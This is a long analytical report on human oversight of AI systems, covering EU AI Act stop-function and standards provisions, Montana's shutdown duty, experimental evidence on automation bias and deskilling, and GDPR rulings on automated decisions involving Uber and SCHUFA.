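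None of these provisions gives power to the patient or job applicant the system affects. However, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a separate right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

### What the stop function must achieve

Under Article 14(4)(e), overseers must be able to interrupt a system through a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, so providers must work out what it means for their own systems. Industrial machines must also comply with the Machinery Regulation's rules on emergency stops.

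Article 14(4)(e) covers the AI system but not the work it was doing, so a supplier can comply without anyone checking that a hospital has enough radiologists to read its scans unaided.

Parliament's 2020 draft covered more of this problem because it required a fall-back plan and required that people be able to regain full control. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as something a provider may use to make a system robust. The Act's power to "reverse" is also narrower than the draft's power to return to an earlier state, because it applies to a single output. For example, a hospital could undo a wrong flag, but Article 14 does not entitle it to last year's version of the software.

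The Act also qualifies the stop function with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider can therefore argue that a stop button would make its system more dangerous, which may be true of emergency braking. But providers can also offer weaker excuses, and the Act does not require a provider who omits the function to show what people can do instead.

### Response times, staffing, drills and proof

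A hospital could follow all these provisions on paper without knowing whether its radiologists could take over in time. The AI Act leaves such details largely to harmonised standards, which are voluntary technical documents. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements it covers.

EN 18229-1 was originally going to be the standard for human oversight. *prSRPS EN 18229*, the project entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), describes a first part covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 1 has since been narrowed to logging, as the May 2026 draft in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows, and human oversight now has its own Part 3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the Part 3 entry from the German standards institute (DIN), lists 7 August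 2026 as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry.

The table compares four omissions from the AI Act with the closest headings in the Part 3 draft, as DIN lists them.

| Omission | What the AI Act has instead | Closest headings in draft EN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | A halt in a safe state, with no time limit | "Reaction timeframe"; "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" |
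| Staffing levels | Two people for remote biometric identification; otherwise no number | "Overload and conflict"; "Review of oversight assignments" |
| Drills | Training, with no mention of practice at taking over | "Training material for designated persons" |
| Proof that oversight works | General testing of the system by the provider | "Testing for automation bias" |

The draft only partly fills the first gap. Its clause on reaction time shares a page with two others, so it probably requires providers to work out a timeframe for each risk rather than setting figures for particular industries. That would still be an improvement. The supplier of the brain-scan tool would have to work out how quickly someone must correct a missed bleed, and a hospital could compare that time with its night staffing. The clause on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible addresses the problem Singapore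 raised about air defence.

Testing for automation bias would also go beyond the Act, which requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. But a test at the supplier's offices cannot show how tired radiologists behave in a particular hospital. The presumption of compliance does not solve this problem, because it covers the requirements for the system, not the deployer's duties under Article 26. A hospital could buy a tool that meets the standard and still assign one radiologist to do the work of three.

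Drills are the clearest omission. Bainbridge warned that manual skills fade without use, and reading training material does not maintain them. A radiologist could complete a course on the tool's limitations without ever working a busy night with it switched off.

EN 18229-3 is also several steps from having legal effect. *Standard Setting*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a six-step process in which the public enquiry is the third step. The standards bodies still have to hold a formal vote and publish the final text, and the Commission then has to assess it.

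Official guidance has not filled the gaps so far. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the guidelines cover only classification and that guidance on the obligations will come later. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which offers practical recommendations until the harmonised standards are ready. But it refers readers to EN 18229-1 for human oversight, and the standard's drafters have since moved that subject to Part 3.

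### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The EU postponed Article 14 partly because the standards were late. In July 2026 it amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to its recitals, delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment systems had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply.

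Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the rules on high-risk systems. The rules apply to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They apply to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, one year later than planned. The brain-scan tool would normally fall under the later date because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

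Even after those dates, Article 111(2) of the AI Act will exempt high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A private clinic could therefore go on using an old tool for years, even if it has no adequate stop function.

The amendment also changes which systems the duty covers and how far it applies. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so software meant only for convenience or efficiency does not become high-risk merely because it is inside a regulated product. Where product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements to avoid duplication. That is reasonable if the product rules cover human oversight, but if they cover only the machine's reliability, people could lose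 a way to intervene.

A related training duty has also become weaker. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support its development. The EU's stated reasons include the burden on smaller companies. Article 26(2) is stricter than this general duty because it requires deployers to choose overseers who already have the necessary competence and training.

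### Effective oversight or only the means for it

No court has yet decided how much Article 14 requires. On a strict reading, the oversight has to work, so a provider or hospital could be in breach if radiologists routinely let the tool's errors through. On a looser reading, the law requires only the equipment and people that make it possible to catch those errors. The answer will affect fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers.

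The wording favours the looser reading. Article 14(1) requires that people "can" oversee the system, and Article 14(4) requires that the system "enable" them to do certain things. Article 26(2) lists the qualities an overseer must have, but not the results they must achieve. A supplier also does not control who reads the scans in a hospital or how many they have to read, so it would be unfair to hold the supplier liable for every mistake that a competent radiologist overlooks.

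Supporters of the strict reading can point to the word "effectively" in Article 14(1), which would add little if any working button were enough. They can also rely on the aim of minimising risk in Article 14(2), because EU courts interpret laws in light of their purpose, and oversight that never catches an error does not minimise risk. Article 9 also requires providers to test that their high-risk systems comply with the Act's requirements, which include Article 14.

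In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act for requiring providers to enable awareness of automation bias without regulating the bias itself. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They want standards that hold both providers and deployers accountable.

The looser reading fits the text better, but it still requires more than a list of features. Whether people can oversee a system effectively depends on how they perform, and a supplier who has never tested this has no evidence that they can. Suppose the supplier plants errors in a set of scans, and radiologists catch most of them when they have unlimited time but few at the speed of a normal shift. The supplier has shown that effective oversight is possible with unlimited time. A hospital whose radiologists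 read scans at the normal speed has then not given them the "necessary support", even if they are all well trained.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why authorities may accept less. A checklist is cheap but can approve oversight that does not work. Experiments with real overseers are expensive and depend heavily on context, and it is unclear when to repeat them. Authorities could compromise by using checklists for most systems and requiring experiments where an undetected error could kill someone. The Act neither requires this nor rules it out.

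### Montana's shutdown duty

Montana's SB 212, the Right to Compute Act, was more direct than the AI Act about what happens after people switch a system off. Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the bill in 2025. Its main purpose is to limit government restrictions on owning and using computing technology, and the shutdown duty was an exception to that approach.

As introduced, Section 4 of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applied to critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. The deployer had to be able to disable the system's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It also had to consider what disruption a full shutdown might cause. It had to implement a risk management policy, test it and review it every year. The policy had to include a fallback mechanism and a plan for running the facility without the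 AI system.

Suppose an AI system controls the pumps and chemical doses at a water treatment plant. Under the original bill, the company would have needed a way to disconnect the system and a tested plan for running the plant without it, which in practice requires operators who still know how to do the job. The word "reasonable" is vague, but a court could interpret it by asking how soon the water would become unsafe. The bill did not specify how many operators the company needed or how to conduct the test, but it addressed response time and testing more directly than Article 14 does.

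The enacted law dropped nearly all of this. In the Montana Legislature's final text, the deployer "shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. Section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), has the same wording.

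This law therefore no longer requires the water company to have a fallback or a means of disconnecting the system. The company must "develop" a policy, but the section does not require it to carry out, test or review that policy. Because the duty begins only after deployment and has no deadline, the AI system could be running the plant before anyone has written the policy.

The law also covers fewer systems than the bill did. It applies only to "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but it does not define "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same term for decisions about people, such as whether to hire or lend to them. If a Montana court followed that usage, the section might not cover software that sets chemical doses, even though it was written for infrastructure. The law also excludes systems for narrow procedural or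 preparatory tasks, in wording that closely resembles the exemptions in Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act.

Neither version of the bill gives a reason for the change. The enacted preamble still mentions industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety, so the legislature did not formally abandon it. The clause accepting federal plans suggests that the legislature wanted to avoid duplicating federal rules. That would explain exempting facilities that already have a federal plan, but not why the others no longer need a tested fallback.

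The change may also make a future shutdown duty harder to introduce in Montana. Under the Right to Compute Act, state and local bodies need a "compelling government interest" to restrict the lawful use of computing in ways that infringe people's property or speech rights. The original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI system and return a facility to human control as an example of such an interest. The enacted law replaces that example with the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a state agency could still argue for a manual fallback at water plants, but it would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. The Montana law does not override federal law, so it would not block federal legislation such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

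## Whether overseers catch a system's errors in experiments

Legal duties to provide a stop button depend on overseers noticing errors, because a radiologist who does not know that the tool has missed a bleed has no reason to press it. Researchers test whether people notice errors by giving them a mixture of right and wrong outputs and recording which ones they accept. Participants often accept wrong outputs, and they also reject correct ones.

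### Removing 12 errors and adding 49

Suppose the hospital's brain-scan tool produces 1,000 results, of which 20 are wrong. A radiologist checks them all, catching 60% of the errors but wrongly overriding 5% of the correct results. She removes 12 errors but adds 49 new ones (5% of 980), so the total rises from 20 to 57.

Her 5% rate sounds low, but there are 49 correct results for every wrong one. To break even, she could override only 12 correct results, or about 1.2% of them. If the tool had made 100 errors instead of 20, she could have overridden 6.7% of the correct results and still broken even. In general, an overseer reduces the number of errors only if

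catch rate × error rate > wrongful override rate × (1 − error rate).

The better the tool, the more sparing its overseer has to be.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but they rarely are. Suppose the tool's 20 errors are all missed bleeds, and the radiologist's 49 are all false alarms that lead to an unnecessary second look. If a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, she is worth having after all.

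| | Tool alone | Tool and radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 20 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 49 |
| Total errors | 20 | 57 |
| Harm, counting a missed bleed as 10 and a false alarm as 1 | 200 | 129 |

The radiologist's interventions are justified once a missed bleed is just over four times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold is higher if she sometimes dismisses correct warnings. Suppose 80 of the 980 correct results are true warnings, and she wrongly overrides 5% of those too. She then adds four missed bleeds and 45 false alarms, and a missed bleed has to be more than 5.6 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify her interventions.

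To judge its overseers, a hospital therefore needs to know how many errors they catch, how many correct results they overturn, and how much harm comes from missing an error or overturning a correct result.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

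In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted performance from personal characteristics. The "generic" models used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

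That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 from a generic one. The paper describes a random draw from professional panels but not how the researchers divided people among the three groups. The groups were almost equal in size within each country and profession, which random assignment would tend to produce.

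The AI graded both applicants and showed how each characteristic had affected their grades. Participants earned more if the person they chose did more sums or repaid more of the loan. The researchers warned participants given the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed the overall outcome. Participants without AI favoured women over men. With the fair AI this bias disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a bias against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

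Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, states that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". That describes the individual choices well but understates the advice's effect, because a small influence on each decision was enough to reverse which gender was at a disadvantage. A manager who looked only at how often these professionals disagreed with the AI would have overestimated their independence.

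Most participants in the experiment would have earned more by following either AI every time, and nobody paid them to be fair. The results therefore show only what professionals do when they have a warning about discrimination and a small financial reason to ignore it. People whose employer had assigned them to prevent discrimination might behave differently. In follow-up interviews and workshops, however, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

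The task was also artificial. Participants chose between two columns of characteristics for an average payment of about €4 to €6. They believed their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation, which the task gave them little chance to do. The experiment also measured bias across many choices, so it does not give a catch rate like the 60% in the hospital example.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

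*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring how often overseers catch a system's errors. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

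The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating. Its last column applies these percentages to the 40 test images.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate number correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 25 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 26 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28 or 29 |

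Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 28 right. By this estimate, the two less experienced groups did worse, and the very experienced radiologists did about as well. The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA, the North American radiology society, still failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. All three groups also disagreed with nearly a fifth of the right suggestions, although the difference between neighbouring ratings may not matter to the patient.

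These percentages probably do not carry over to a real clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The gap between the table's two columns also combines the help the radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

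In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. The AI raised false alarms on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the false-alarm cases as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3% after seeing the AI's finding. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Experience may therefore protect people fully in some tasks and only partly in others, though each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

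An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually high share of errors, but it concerns the most dangerous failure in the hospital example. The radiologist can catch a missed bleed only if she searches the scans that the tool has passed as clear, and having the tool may make her search them less well.

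In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. Having a senior colleague give the first opinion instead of an AI would therefore not necessarily solve the problem.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

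On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64) but slightly worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23).

People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same earlier study, both of which the AI performed with 73% accuracy.

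| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The experiments suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who know little about hotel reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject, so they reject correct ones. This is the problem in the hospital example, where overseers override so many correct results that the harm outweighs the benefit of the errors they catch.

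Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as most overseers of high-risk systems do. They gained on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain could have been due to chance. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the overall average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

These experiments used AI that is now outdated, as did a later trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews. In that trial, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models do not remove the difficulty, because as AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the overseer performs worse than the system.

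Evidence from real screening is more encouraging. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial shows that radiologists did better with AI, but because it had no group in which AI worked alone, it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors they caught.

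Oversight can still be useful despite the meta-analysis's finding, because most of the experiments measured performance in general, while oversight is meant to reduce harm. An overseer who lowers average accuracy may be worthwhile if she prevents a few disasters, as the radiologist is when a missed bleed counts ten times as much as a false alarm. The finding does support the EDPS's warning against assuming that people and machines do better together.

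### Warnings, training, explanations and deciding first

After describing the mammography experiment, the EDPS suggests showing users how confident the AI is and training them in its strengths and limitations. The evidence for both is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference on average, and they advise researchers to focus on other things.

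An article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of using it. According to Sánchez, one reason is that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the AI has made its prediction, so they can be persuasive without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

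Warnings do not seem to be enough either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but it still shifted their choices. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

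Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half received unaltered advice from a language model on six written cases, and the other half received advice with serious errors on three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. Because all the doctors were trained, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It does show that a hospital cannot treat completed training as proof that its overseers will resist bad advice.

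Changing when people see an AI's advice looks more promising than explaining the advice to them. In a 2021 online experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice. Some participants had to make their own decision first, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer who chose software by user satisfaction might reject them.

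Deciding before seeing the system's output could also increase wrongful overrides. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors may have gained so little from GPT-4 partly because they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to measure both missed errors and wrongful overrides when testing such a design. If independent judgment raised the radiologist's catch rate from 60% to 80% but her wrongful override rate from 5% to 8%, she would catch four more errors and wrongly override 29 more correct results.

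Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing the work instead, so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments they found had tried this, and the gain was too uncertain to rely on. Dividing the work would also leave the AI's share unchecked unless someone else were assigned to check it.

### Loss of skill after using AI

Experiments in which the AI makes wrong suggestions measure how people perform while it is running, but a duty to restore control also depends on how they perform once it is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps (growths in the bowel). Doctors there then used the AI on some days and worked without it on others.

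The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

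But something other than the AI could have caused the fall. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload might have left doctors more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubted that doctors who averaged over 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

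Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The largest falls were at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, and those rates might simply have returned to normal. However, the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The later group also included more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, so the rate should, if anything, have risen.

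Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues see this as a sign that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits, because doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI, which makes it harder to conclude that AI caused the decline in unaided detection.

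In a newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
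|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The AI helped inexperienced doctors while it was on, but they showed no lasting gain or loss in skill. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the earlier odds. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a loss that large, but not against a smaller one. The Norwegian study was not randomised either, and three of its inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

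The Polish result is therefore best treated as a warning that needs testing. In a published reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues called it hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply move their attention to other parts of the job when a machine reliably does one part. They say this becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills people need when the machine fails. Like Bainbridge, they recommend regular practice without the automation. They also want separate records of performance with and without AI.

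All the doctors in both studies had learned to work without AI, so neither study tests Bainbridge's larger fear, which was about people who have never worked without automation.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Unlike employers, experimenters know the right answer to every case. A hospital may learn of a missed bleed only when the patient gets worse. Laboratory tasks are therefore a good way to test whether people can detect a particular kind of error at all, and which design helps them most. If experienced radiologists cannot see an error in a quiet room with time to spare, there is little reason to expect them to see it on a night shift.

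Experiments are much less reliable for predicting how often overseers will fail at work, because errors are usually far more common in the laboratory. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied how radiologists respond to a set of mammograms in which half show cancer, whereas in the Swedish trial fewer than one woman in 100 had a cancer that screening detected. A real overseer who rarely meets an error might be less alert than a volunteer. But the real overseer also has a patient to protect, could lose their licence, and can often ask a colleague or order another test.

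Some failures never appear in a laboratory because they build up across a whole organisation. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independent had evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out the overall error rate.

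Other settings need different experiments. For a driver taking over from an automated car, the main question is how quickly the driver can understand the road again. For offices, *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) calls for surveys and direct observation of how often people override AI and what they do when they are supposed to be checking it.

Override rates are easy to collect but can be misleading. In the hospital example, the radiologist overrides 61 of the tool's 1,000 results, and 49 of those overrides are mistakes. A manager who saw only the 6.1% override rate might take it as evidence of careful oversight. To discover the mistakes, the hospital would have to establish the right answer for a sample of the results, including some the radiologist accepted.

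## Human review of automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, usually requires an organisation to have a specific justification for leaving an important decision about someone entirely to software. This requirement does not apply if a human reviewer takes a real part in the decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out what counts as a real part. No court has yet done this for Article 14 of the AI Act.

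### What "solely automated" means

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or ending someone's work would normally qualify, while recommending a film would not. The rule covers profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's reliability.

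Solely automated decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, explains that a human reviewer can matter both before and after a decision. Taking part beforehand can keep the decision from being solely automated, and reviewing it afterwards provides a safeguard.

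Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than symbolic and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Otherwise, an organisation could easily avoid the article by paying a clerk to approve whatever the software proposed.

### The drivers dismissed by Uber

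The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test on 4 April 2023, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber also said that its internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information. Uber told the drivers that the decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts.

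In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had accepted this as meaningful human involvement. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court relied on Uber's explanation that the specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that both employees had to agree.

The appeal court found that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and it saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the reviewers worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", and that it had therefore breached Article 22 for these three drivers.

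The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. The court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible.

Uber could not prove that its Kraków team had studied the trip records carefully, though the court did not find that the reviewers had simply clicked through the cases. An interview with the driver is useful evidence of human review, because the driver may know something that the software's data does not show, such as why a trip took an odd route. But it is an imperfect test, because an employee can listen politely and then follow the software anyway. The practical lesson for employers is to record what reviewers looked at and what might have changed their minds.

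The court also ordered Uber to explain the decisions. Metikoš reports that drivers were entitled to know which factors the system had considered and their approximate weight, and that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold everything. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers. Uber was ordered to pay €584,000 for this failure, according to the drivers' union ADCU (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*).

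However, the appeal court held that this right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision made by a person, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a driver who is interviewed by Uber may get a better hearing but lose the right to learn how the software assessed the case.

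### The fine and the class action of 2026

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that no human took part when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings.

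The authority found no reviewers at all in this case, whereas in the 2023 case Uber had reviewers but could not show that they affected the decisions. The authority also treated a temporary suspension as significant enough for Article 22 to apply, because a suspended driver cannot earn money through the app. A company therefore cannot rely only on a careful final review if software has already stopped someone from working.

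Uber disputes the findings, stating in Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) that suspensions are usually brief and that it never automates permanent deactivations. The claim about deactivations contradicts the authority's account of low ratings. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal and that only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine.

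A Dutch foundation is also bringing a class action over much smaller and more frequent decisions. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its summons, alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically choosing a driver for each trip and setting the driver's pay. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these figures.

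If the foundation wins, adding a reviewer would hardly help Uber, because nobody could consider every trip in the time a passenger is willing to wait. Uber would have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it sets pay. A person could still control the rules in advance and investigate a driver's complaint about a month's earnings, but would not be making each decision.

### Credit scores that other firms follow

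Often one organisation produces a score and another makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to explain her score, but it disclosed only the general method and kept the weights of the factors secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

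The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a bad score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people could be left without an explanation of their score. The agency would not have to explain it because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

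The ruling makes it harder for companies to avoid the duty by dividing the work between them. A loan officer's signature does not protect the credit agency if the officer nearly always follows the score. But the Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and it was considering a score that one company supplies to another. It did not settle how its reasoning would apply to an employer that produces and uses its own scores.

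In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that a person is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A complicated formula is not enough. If a company claims that its trade secrets are at risk, a court or regulator must weigh them against the person's rights.

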